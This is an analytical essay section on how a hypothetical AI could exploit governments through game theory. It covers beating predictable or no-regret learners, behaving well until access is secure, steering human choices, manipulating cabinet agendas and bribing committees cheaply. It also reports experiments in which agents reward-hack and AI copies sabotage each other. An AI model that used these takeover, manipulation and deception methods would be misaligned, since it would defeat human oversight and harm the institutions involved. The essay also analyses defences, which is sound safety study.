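These results are good evidence that a modest advantage in memory or complexity gains little against an opponent that randomises well. Suppose an AI had beaten a predictable ministry for months, then faced inspectors who tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to inspect. Its records of past inspections would become useless, and no amount of extra memory would help.

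Governments seldom behave like this. Inspectors work to a calendar, agencies publish their procedures, and officials who have to justify a decision would rather cite a rule than say they chose at random. There are exceptions, such as tax authorities that select some returns for audit at random. When an institution follows habits, an AI may need very little extra complexity to exploit them, as the three-state AI did against the two ministries. But even perfect randomisation cannot make up for payoffs that favour the AI from the start.

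The number of states is also a poor measure of intelligence. Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing it, and assumes that players can consider every strategy within their limit. A real cabinet can't, so it might adopt a procedure with thousands of special cases that does worse than choosing at random. An AI's main advantage might be finding good strategies rather than carrying out complicated ones, and the theorems don't measure how much that would help.

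The advantage also depends on how quickly rounds are played. According to Neyman and Spencer, an opponent with enough memory can fully exploit an n-state automaton if the number of rounds is much larger than n log n. For 1,000 states, n log n is about 7,000. That many rounds would take more than 130 years at one inspection a week, but about two hours at one attempted login a second. A fast-thinking AI would therefore gain little from these methods in a contest that moves as slowly as government ministries do, but it could learn a great deal from an automated security system.

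Real contests rarely repeat in the same form for that long, and early losses count. The theorems use long-run averages, which no finite number of lost rounds can change, so an AI that loses 999 times before identifying the ministry's strategy still counts as a complete winner. For the shipping AI, a single loss could end the game before it had learned anything useful. A government that tosses a coin still loses half the rounds, and one of those losses might give the AI something the government could never take back.

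## How a strategic player gains from an opponent who learns predictably

Few governments make decisions at random, but most learn from experience. An institution that drops failing policies is harder to beat than one that follows a fixed strategy. But if the institution learns predictably, an AI can choose its own actions to influence what the institution learns.

### Guessing what others will guess

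In one game, everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Nobody should pick more than 67, since two thirds of the average can't exceed that. If everyone realises this, nobody should pick more than about 44, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the game's only equilibrium. Most people stop well before 0, and averages in the thirties are common among first-time players. If the average is 36, the best number is 24, and a player who picks 0 loses to everyone who picked a number between 1 and 47.

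Level-k reasoning is a simple model of how people play such games. A level-0 player picks at random, so a group of them averages about 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and picks 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. When the average is 36, the winning number is 24, so level 2 comes very close, while levels 1 and 3 each miss by about nine.

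Overestimating an opponent can do just as much harm in the inspection game. Suppose the ministry always returns to North because it once found files there. An AI that expects this hides the files in South and wins, but one that expects the ministry to foresee the move to South leaves them in North, where the ministry finds them.

Ideal play is enough in some contests. In the two-player guessing game, the lower number always wins, so a player who picks 0 cannot lose. Tossing a coin likewise protects an AI in the inspection game, but it doesn't let the AI exploit a ministry that always inspects North. To benefit from an opponent's mistakes, a player needs an accurate model of that opponent, which it can have without being an ideal agent.

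### Learning without regret

A learner's regret compares its results with those of the best single action, judged in hindsight against the same moves by the opponent:

regret = best total from any single action − learner's actual total

For example, if the files were in North on 60 of 100 days, a ministry that always inspected North would have found them 60 times, so a ministry that found them 57 times has a regret of three finds. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does.

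Simple methods achieve this without knowledge of the opponent. Multiplicative weights, for example, gives each action a weight, raises the weight when the action would have done well, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. Institutions do something roughly similar when they move money toward programmes with good records.

An AI with enough memory can beat a finite automaton in nearly every round of the inspection game, but it cannot do this to a no-regret learner. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that in any zero-sum game, the long-run average payoff of a player facing a no-regret learner is at most the highest expected payoff that player could guarantee by randomizing, which is 0 in the inspection game.

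Dealings between an AI and a government are often not zero-sum. Suppose that each week the shipping AI either behaves or exploits its access to the port's computers, and the government either leaves that access open or restricts it. The AI's payoff is listed first.

| | Government restricts access | Government leaves access open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI exploits access** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **AI behaves** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

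In a single week, the AI does better by exploiting its access whatever the government does, so the government restricts access and the AI gets 2. If the AI can commit in advance to behaving just over half the time, in randomly chosen weeks, the government does better by leaving access open, and the AI averages almost 3.5. This is the AI's Stackelberg value, the most it can get by committing to a strategy first, given the government's best response.

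Deng and colleagues showed that a strategic player can get about its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, even without a binding commitment. The player uses the same random mixture every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is clearly the learner's best. The learner must eventually choose that response in nearly every round, or its regret would keep growing. The proof assumes that the learner has no redundant option, meaning one that some mixture of its other options always matches or beats. The strategic player needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its learning method.

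The AI can also earn 3.5 by behaving for 50 weeks and then exploiting its access for 50. Suppose the government starts with open access and always picks the policy with the better total record. After 50 weeks, open access has a record of 50 points and restricted access has 0. Each week of exploitation adds 1 point to the record for restricted access and none to the record for open access. The records only become equal at the end of week 100, so the government leaves access open throughout. It ends with 50 points, the same as it would have earned by using either policy every week, so it has no regret.

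The second plan is more dangerous, although its average is the same, because 50 uninterrupted weeks of access might give the AI lasting control.

### A game in which the AI earns more

Deng and colleagues proved that against a no-regret learner with only two actions, such as a government choosing between two policies, the strategic player's long-run average payoff cannot exceed its Stackelberg value. It sometimes can when the learner has three actions. The payoffs below come from their example, with 0.1 in place of a small positive number. The AI chooses the row.

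| | Left | Mid | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The AI profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If the AI commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid, and the AI loses 2 a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it gains nothing on average when the learner plays Right. The AI's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

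Now suppose they play 200 rounds. The AI plays Top for the first 100 and Bottom for the rest. The learner starts with Left and in each later round picks the action that would have earned the most so far, keeping its current action if there is a tie.

| Before round | Record of Left | Record of Mid | Record of Right | Learner plays | AI gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | Left | 0 |
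| 101 | 10 | −100 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 112 | −1 | −89 | 0 | Right | 2 |
| 200 | −89 | −1 | 0 | Right | 2 |

The AI earns nothing in the first half but gives Mid a terrible record. When it switches to Bottom, Mid becomes the learner's best reply, but Mid's record needs 100 rounds to recover. Left falls behind Right after 11 rounds, and the learner plays Right for the remaining 89. The AI earns 178 in total, or 0.89 a round. In longer games, with a smaller number in place of 0.1, its average approaches 1. The AI also has to know when to stop playing Bottom, because Mid would soon take the lead if it continued.

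This strategy works against learning methods that Deng and colleagues call mean-based, which almost never choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Multiplicative weights and several other standard algorithms are mean-based. The learner in the example ends with a total of −1, while its best single action would have earned 0, so its regret over 200 rounds is only 1.

A learner has no swap regret if, in the long run, it could not have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used it. The learner here fails this stricter test, because it earned nothing in the 89 rounds when it played Right and would have earned 89 by playing Mid instead. Against a learner with no swap regret, the strategic player cannot average more than its Stackelberg value. In the rounds when such a learner plays Right, for example, Right must be close to the best reply to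 the AI's average behaviour in those rounds, so the AI earns no more than it could have earned by committing to that behaviour.

The same test explains why a learner with only two actions is safe. The learner can replace Left with Right, replace Right with Left, or do both. If it could not have gained from either replacement alone, it could not have gained from both.

A standard method converts a no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret, so a government that used such algorithms could protect itself. A ministry could apply the same idea by hand. For each policy, it would ask whether another would have done better during the weeks that policy was in force.

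### How hard it is to find the best plan

The AI's plan in the 200-round game is simple enough to work out by hand, but larger games can be much harder. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) assumed that a strategic player knows all the payoffs and the learner's exact method. They proved that in games that are not zero-sum, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan within a certain fixed payoff per round of the best one, unless P = NP. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The result covers a broad class of mean-based learners, and choosing at random doesn't help.

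The proof turns a known hard problem into a game. The problem is to find a large set of points in a network, no two of which are directly linked. In the game, the strategic player first "activates" a point and then "harvests" a reward from it. Activating two linked points draws the learner toward actions that give the strategic player no reward. Any plan that earns enough reward therefore identifies a large set of unlinked points.

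The theorem gives a government little protection, because the hard games are specially constructed and the result concerns only plans that come close to the best possible one. An AI trying to take over needs only a good enough plan, and it might find one by trial and error.

In zero-sum games, a strategic player can easily find a good plan but gains little from it. The player works out the learner's current probabilities and plays the best reply. Its total then falls short of the best possible plan's by at most the learner's regret. It makes extra gains because the learner is slow to drop bad actions and react to changes. At common learning rates, these gains grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, they would be on the order of 100 points, or 0.01 a round. That might be enough for an AI that needed only a few early wins.

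A strategic player that faces several learners at once can lose even the basic guarantee of earning its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives a counterexample that could describe two agencies choosing between two computer systems. Each agency earns 1 if they choose the same system and 0 if they don't. The AI earns 1 if both choose the second system. If both agencies happen to start with the first system, they never regret keeping it, so the AI gets 0 forever. Its Stackelberg value is 1, assuming the agencies settle on the outcome that suits it.

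In a variation, the agencies' choices repeat every three rounds. Both agencies have no regret, but the AI averages −1/3, less than it would get from any equilibrium between them. D'Andrea proved that a weaker guarantee holds if the learners meet a standard similar to no swap regret. The strategic player can then secure what it would earn from the least favourable stable pattern of joint behaviour, including patterns in which the learners coordinate their moves.

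In both counterexamples, the strategic player loses because it has only one possible action and so can't influence the others. An AI with more options might be able to push the agencies toward the second system.

### Extortion and its price

Theorems about learners assume that the learner cares only about its own payoff. People often care about fairness too, which affects how well an opponent can exploit them. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that depend only on the last round and give their user the larger share of the gains from cooperation. Like the government's rule for the truce in the previous section, these strategies make full cooperation the other side's most profitable reply, while their user cooperates less.

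*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested such strategies on 60 first-year biology students at two German universities. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without knowing how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they faced. Each player earned 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 50 cents.

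The most extortionate program cooperated only if the student had cooperated in the previous round. Even then, it cooperated 69 per cent of the time if it had also cooperated in that round and 54 per cent of the time if it had not. In a long game, this enforces a fixed relation between the average payoffs in cents:

student's payoff − 10 = ⅓ × (program's payoff − 10)

A student who always cooperates should earn about 19 cents a round, and the program about 37. Never cooperating should earn the student only 10 cents, so a player interested only in money would cooperate.

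Most students didn't, and the program earned 19.2 cents a round, about half of what the theory predicts against a fully cooperative player, while the students earned about 13. The most generous program, which let its partners come out ahead, earned 23.7 cents, and its partners earned about 28. Together, the two generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the two extortionate ones.

Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against extortionate programs and 68 per cent against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion refused to cooperate at all. Each ten-percentage-point drop in a student's cooperation rate cost the strongly extortionate program 2.9 cents a round and the student 1.1 cents. The students may not have had time to learn that giving in would earn them more, but they cooperated more with the generous programs, which were equally complicated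 and offered similar incentives. Over half of the participants said that equality had influenced their choices.

Later experiments between people suggest that extortion works better when the extortioner has power from another source. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power than their partners. In one version of the game, powerful players who used extortion earned 27.1 cents, while their partners earned 16.1. Powerful players who did not use extortion earned 22.1 cents. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes a 49-round game in which extortioners earned less than generous players until the experimenters added a €10 bonus. Their partners punished them by refusing to cooperate, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

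D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that people succeeded at extortion only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

These results count against the idea that a clever strategy can by itself subdue a government. An AI that demanded most of the benefits of a truce might get nothing from ministers who would rather lose money than submit. Extortion also requires the extortioner to change its strategy more slowly than its victim does, and governments are slow to change theirs.

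### Training a program to steer people

An AI can avoid this kind of resistance if people don't notice that it is influencing them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs to do this. They recorded people doing an ordinary version of a task and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by letting it practise on the network, and tested the adversary on new people.

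In one task, people chose 100 times between two squares on a screen, and each choice earned either a reward or nothing. The adversary's goal was to make them prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The network was trained on data from 484 people. When the adversary was tested on 157 others, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect from equal rewards.

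The adversary met its quota by assigning rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so few people saw those rewards. When someone strayed from the target square, the adversary briefly made rewards on the target more frequent. Some people tended to go back to the target after an unrewarded try at the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they left it.

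Its success depended on having the right model of its opponent. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from past rewards. That adversary led Q-learners to the target 73 per cent of the time, but led the network that imitated people there only 58 per cent of the time. The adversary trained for use on people led Q-learners to the target only 55 per cent of the time.

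In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare symbols appeared and got no information about how each person was doing. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The last task was closest to a contest between an AI and a government. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and chose how much to invest with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, which tried to maximise its own earnings, played against 209 people. It repaid generously early on to win their trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a version trained to equalise earnings, which played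 against 155 people. The AI that behaves for 50 weeks and then exploits its access uses the same strategy.

A competition suggests that mathematical models of how people learn can steer their choices better than psychological intuition can. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) describes the competition, in which academic teams used either such models or qualitative principles from psychology. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, a model called CATIE beat both the psychological strategies and models based on Q-learning.

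These experiments are good evidence that a program can influence individuals in simple, repeated tasks without being an ideal agent. They are weaker evidence about institutions. Dezfouli and colleagues had records of hundreds of people doing almost exactly the task they wanted to manipulate, but no one has similar records of cabinets responding to hostile AI. An AI could find plenty of data on routine decisions such as customs inspections and loan approvals, so it would probably learn to steer a customs office long before a cabinet in a crisis.

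### Rules that resist a cleverer adviser

A government can also defend itself by choosing decision rules that work even against a much more capable opponent. *Asymmetric Rationality* (Liu and Miao, 2025) studies an agency with limited memory making one decision with the help of an expert adviser. The adviser knows the truth but wants the same answer whatever the truth is. The adviser can choose when to stop producing evidence, but cannot fake or hide the results. One example is a drug regulator assessing evidence from a pharmaceutical company.

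Suppose the shipping AI asks a ministry for control of the port's cranes. The ministry thinks this is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The ministry approves the request once passes outnumber failures by a large enough margin, but it never permanently rejects it. If the ministry's memory limits how far failures can outnumber passes in its tally, the AI can keep testing until a lucky run wins it approval, and this will happen even if its control of the cranes would be unsafe.

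Liu and Miao prove that the ministry can do no better than a rule with these features:

- Approval and rejection are both final.
- If the AI stops providing evidence before a final decision, the ministry rejects the request.

The AI then has no reason to stop early, and it cannot reopen a rejected request. The simplest such rule has three memory states, "undecided", "approved" and "rejected". It decides after one test and is right 70 per cent of the time. With five states, the ministry can wait until it has seen two more results of one kind than of the other. It is then right 84 per cent of the time, but needs between three and four tests on average.

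The ministry can get still more accuracy from its small memory by hesitating. When it is one step from a final decision and receives another result pointing the same way, it acts on that result with probability one in ten and otherwise stays where it is. A contrary result always moves it back to the middle. This raises its accuracy to 91 per cent, but also raises the average number of tests to about 23. As the probability of acting shrinks towards zero, accuracy approaches 93 per cent.

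Protection against manipulation takes surprisingly little memory. With one extra memory state, an agency facing a biased adviser can do as well as an agency whose evidence comes from a source with no stake in the decision. This holds even if the adviser knows the agency's rule and current state.

The drawback is that the agency ignores new evidence once it has decided, so its mistakes become permanent. Because the rule involves random choices, two ministries that follow it and see the same evidence can also reach opposite decisions and never change them.

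The hesitant ministry's rule depends on the AI being unable to reapply under another name. If control of the cranes would be unsafe, the ministry still approves it about 9 per cent of the time, so ten separate applications, each with new tests, would give the AI about a 59 per cent chance of at least one approval. The rule depends just as much on the AI being unable to fake evidence, because an AI that controlled the testing equipment would defeat every rule of this kind.

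### Fixed rules and slow revision

Rigidity can make a government easy or hard to exploit, depending on the game. In the inspection game, a fixed calendar lets the AI know in advance when inspections will happen. In the game about access to the port's computers, a government that always restricts access gets a payoff of 1 a week, because the AI's best reply is to exploit whatever access it has left. The government that learned from its record averaged only 0.5. The rigid government did better because the AI had no way to influence its policy.

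The government could achieve the same result with less harm to the port's business by leaving access open until the first abuse and then restricting it permanently. While the AI behaves, the government gets 1 a week and the AI gets 3, more than the 2 a week the AI would get after being caught. This rule fails if a single abuse would be enough to seize control, or if the AI expects the arrangement to end soon anyway.

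A government can also fix its rules without making its moves predictable, for instance by requiring inspectors to choose sites by lot. Changing procedures or rotating staff without notice could help too, by making the AI's model of the government outdated. The adversaries in Dezfouli and colleagues' study lost most of their influence when they faced a kind of learner they had not trained on.

Revising policies slowly helps a government resist extortion but is dangerous when the AI's behaviour suddenly changes. The government that judged its policies by their whole record took 50 weeks to respond to abuse. If it had looked only at the last ten weeks, it would have responded after about five. The AI could still average 3.5 by alternating between good and bad weeks, but it would have much less time to do anything that required uninterrupted access.

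## One coordinated actor against many divided ones

A government can use a manipulation-resistant rule only if its members agree to adopt it and then follow it. Coordination is arguably the most important of the four strategic advantages, because a group can lose to a single actor even when every member is consistent, well informed and able to look ahead.

### Leading a majority where nobody wants to go

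In the first section, the cabinet's majority preferences formed a cycle among disconnecting the AI, negotiating with the company and monitoring the AI in secret. Suppose the AI drafts the cabinet's papers and adds a fourth option, "self-report", under which ministers rely on the company's account of what the AI is doing. Every minister ranks self-report just below secret monitoring.

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
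| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interior | Disconnect | Negotiate | Monitor | Self-report |
| Trade | Negotiate | Monitor | Self-report | Disconnect |
| Defence | Monitor | Self-report | Disconnect | Negotiate |

The government is already monitoring the AI in secret. The AI schedules three votes, each between the current policy and one alternative:

1. Interior and Trade vote to replace monitoring with negotiation.
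2. Interior and Defence vote to replace negotiation with disconnection.
3. Trade and Defence vote to replace disconnection with self-reporting.

At every step, two of the three ministers got a policy they preferred to the previous one, yet all three now have a policy they like less than the one they started with.

Ministers who knew the whole schedule could avoid this. In the second vote, Interior and Trade would keep negotiation, because they would see that it would later beat self-reporting and that disconnection would lose to it. But the AI could change the procedure and first ask the cabinet whether to adopt self-reporting. If the cabinet refused, it would vote on whether to disconnect, and if it refused that too, it would choose between negotiating and monitoring. Negotiation would win the last vote, so Interior and Defence would vote to disconnect before reaching it. Trade and Defence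 would foresee this and accept self-reporting at once, so this time looking ahead would lead the ministers to the bad outcome.

Earlier theorists had found that strategic voting greatly reduces an agenda-setter's power. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, this work had considered only "amendment agendas", like the first schedule, but the US Congress often uses other kinds. Under the procedures that real legislatures allow, an agenda-setter has more influence, even over members who vote strategically.

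*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) treats policies as points in a space with several dimensions, such as how much of the port the AI may run and how much the government spends on overseeing it. It shows that unless some policy can defeat or tie with every other, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other, including policies that everyone likes less than some alternative. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to a much wider range of preferences.

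To see how the chain works, suppose each of the three ministers has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it. The three ideals form a triangle with sides of 10, and the cabinet's policy starts at the centre. The table shows how far the policy is from each minister's ideal after each vote.

| Policy | Interior | Trade | Defence | Who votes for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | |
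| First replacement | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.7 | Interior, Trade |
| Second replacement | 13.1 | 4.9 | 8.6 | Trade, Defence |
| Third replacement | 13.0 | 17.8 | 8.5 | Interior, Defence |

Each new proposal is slightly better for two ministers and much worse for the third. After three votes, the policy is further from what each minister wants than it was at the start, and more votes could move it further still.

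Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving policy a long way through a series of votes is usually harder than the theorem suggests. They used a circle called the yolk, roughly the smallest that touches every line dividing the voters' ideal policies in half. A single vote can move policy at most the yolk's width farther from its centre, which is 5.8 for the three ministers. When the yolk is small, an agenda-setter needs a long series of odd-looking proposals to move policy far from the centre, while moving it back is easy.

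Sometimes the agenda hardly matters. *No Way Out* (2025) notes that under conditions common in politics, one option beats every other in a head-to-head vote and wins whatever the procedure. For example, if the ministers disagreed only about how strictly to control the AI, the middle minister's preferred level would be such an option.

Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, tested experimentally whether a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They had met the problem in their own flying club, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. There were a few hundred possibilities, and members felt strongly about them. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that such control is possible in some circumstances, though they did not yet know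 how wide that range was. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) points out that these experiments severely restricted conversation between participants. Ministers can talk to each other, so an AI drafting their papers might find them harder to lead than those participants.

The AI would also need to know what each minister wanted, and the ministers would have to let it write the agenda. That role depends on trust, and the government could take it away if it became suspicious of the AI.

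### Buying a decision for almost nothing

An outsider with no control over the agenda can still exploit a divided group. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that a briber who can pay more for decisive votes than for others can sometimes buy a committee's decision for almost nothing.

Suppose the port authority has a board of five, and each member would lose 10 if the board passed a motion giving the AI control of the cranes. The motion needs three votes. The AI promises each member who votes yes 11 if exactly three members vote yes, and 0.01 otherwise. A member who votes no gets nothing from the AI.

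| Other members voting yes | Payoff from voting yes | Payoff from voting no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 11 − 10 = 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.01 − 10 = −9.99 | −10 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all five vote yes. Nobody's vote is decisive, and the AI pays 0.05 in total for a motion that costs the board 50. If one person made the decision alone, the AI would have to pay that person at least 10.

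The same trick works on a committee of any size, under any voting rule short of unanimity. Dal Bó also found that the briber can leave some members out. With a board of five, four offers are enough, so the motion could pass four to one, and the split could look like an ordinary disagreement.

Agreeing to vote no does not help the board, because each of the five members can still gain 0.01 by breaking the agreement. A binding pact helps if any member who votes yes must pay a fine to the others, since the AI then has to cover the fine as well. Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties can serve as such pacts.

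Secret ballots also make bribery more expensive. When the AI cannot see how each member voted, it can pay only for the result and must compensate three members in full, which costs about 30. A briber who sees the final tally could try a more complicated scheme, but Dal Bó found such schemes fragile.

But secrecy removes a different protection, the fear members may have of the public's reaction to their votes. Suppose each would lose 2 in reputation for being seen to vote yes. In an open ballot, the AI can buy the board for about 10 by covering those losses alone. In a secret ballot, the price is about 36 if the public would blame every member for a bad decision. If the loss of reputation is 20 instead of 2, the price is about 90 either way, but open voting lets the public see which members to replace.

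Requiring unanimity makes every vote decisive and raises the price to 50, but it gives every member a veto over useful motions. A compromise is to let the board switch to unanimity by a separate secret vote when it feels under pressure. If all five members must agree to switch, the AI can block the switch by paying only one of them about 10. The price of blocking it is 30 if three votes are enough, and 50 if any member can demand unanimity.

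The scheme also depends on trust. If the members think there is less than a 91 per cent chance that the AI will pay, a decisive yes vote is no longer worth casting. Even then, all five may vote yes if each expects the others to, since no single vote will be decisive. Dal Bó has in mind a briber like a large corporation, which keeps its promises because it will deal with many legislatures over the years. An AI in hiding has no reputation for keeping promises, and no court would enforce its offers. It could lodge the money with someone the members trust, but it would need 33 to cover three decisive votes, even if it got the money back afterwards.

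Dal Bó suggests that costless bribery may explain why some groups obtain political favours so cheaply. In one set of American data, the benefits to interest groups were worth around 10,000 times what they spent on politics. This gap is at best suggestive evidence of costless bribery, because groups can receive favours for many reasons. An AI would also lose the ability to bribe at no cost if a rival began offering bribes, unless the cost of competing kept rivals away.

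A single vote is seldom a takeover, because next month's board can reverse it. The danger is greatest when a decision is hard to undo and the AI can break its promises afterwards without serious consequences. A commenter on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post, pointed out that local rebels joined the Spanish conquest of the Americas in large numbers, wrongly expecting to keep a privileged position afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could have similar help, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions in which the AI advises one side and somehow ends up in charge. But the Spanish also took rulers hostage and carried diseases to which the local people had no immunity, so their victories don't show how much their opponents' divisions helped them.

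### Whether copies of an AI act as one

These methods assume that the outsider is a single actor, which human conspirators usually aren't. Nick Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people about to seize power must fear a smaller coalition of insiders as well as infiltration from outside. If eleven officers seize a government, six of them can expel the other five and divide the spoils. Four of the six can then expel the other two. An officer who foresees this has good reason to stay out of the plot or report it.

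Bostrom argues that an AI might not have this problem, because its parts need not have conflicting interests. Shulman makes a related argument about software copies of human brains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. He expects evolutionary pressures to favour groups of copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group, and says such groups would coordinate better internally.

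Bostrom's argument shows that copies of an AI could share one aim. Whether copies of an actual model do depends on how developers train them and what their users ask for. Forty copies of the shipping AI have the same training, but they work for forty companies, follow different instructions and see different documents.

By 2025, developers were already using teams of AI agents for practical work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) lists several examples, including a team involved in OpenAI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It predicts that developers, who had mostly relied on elaborate instructions, will increasingly train agents to cooperate. According to Glasp's *Agents as Teammates*, Anthropic's own tests found that its research system, in which one agent directed several others, beat a single agent by 90.2 per cent.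 Systems in which agents organised themselves did worse and rarely reached customers.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents shared a forum while searching for security flaws in 15 software projects. The team, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens, the units of text that models process. Independent agents with assigned places to search found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. This comparison overstates the team's advantage, because about half its discoveries were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look. In the places both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. But the team's agents built their own tools and began to specialise, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

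Agents looking for flaws can work in parallel, and a flaw one agent misses does not affect the others' work. Coordination was much worse when the agents depended on one another. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents running on older models made hundreds of conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. Agents running on some newer models avoided conflicts by working almost alone. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, shared code freely and still combined most of their changes. Making one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. A takeover would resemble building the game more than searching for flaws, because its steps depend on one another.

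### When thinking alike helps

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices even without communicating, which can help them coordinate. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic put between three and eight agents in charge of competing shops and gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Forty shipping AIs that would all pick the same moment to act might not need to send any messages that the police could intercept.

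The same tendency hurts when the copies need to do different things. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents sharing a limited computer system all tried to push their own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Similarity also removes much of the benefit of having many copies. Condorcet's juries gained reliability because their members judged independently, so copies that always agree are no more reliable together than one alone. Once investigators discover how one copy hides its files, they may also know how to find those of the other thirty-nine.

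Groups of agents also pool information badly. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents. Facts shared by all four supported the wrong answer, while facts known to only one agent supported the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups using the other models between 17 and 36 per cent. Human committees make the same mistake, but human institutions also have courts, markets and reputations to help them decide whom to believe. Anthropic says agents have no equivalent yet.

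A government could exploit this. In another experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As it lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. So investigators who fed false reports to some of the shipping AI's copies might confuse older models much more than newer ones.

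Anthropic's most direct test of Bostrom's argument used three copies of the same model. Each was told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's work, locked one another's accounts and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. So identical training does not guarantee a common purpose when the copies have conflicting orders. A government might be able to divide an AI's copies by giving them incompatible tasks.

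Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI teams are strong at work they can divide cleanly and unreliable at work that requires joint planning. Newer models are narrowing this gap, so the weakness may not last. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, though often after one copy had already locked out the others. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

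### Habits that spread between agents

Misbehaviour can spread through a team without anyone organising it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code to produce the answer the faulty test expected.

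When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed then cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record (59 of 172) also cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheat in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. If monitoring systems copied one another this way, one faulty system could weaken many of a government's safeguards at once.

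But the agents' shared habit of cheating was not a shared plan. Members of a conspiracy divide the work, adjust to one another's progress and accept losses for the common goal. The agents in these experiments did none of this. Each cheated to pass its own test, and no agent's success depended on anyone else's cheating. Nor was the original cheat directing the others, since recommending its method in the team's chat barely changed the number of imitators (53 of 84 agents, compared with 54 without the message).

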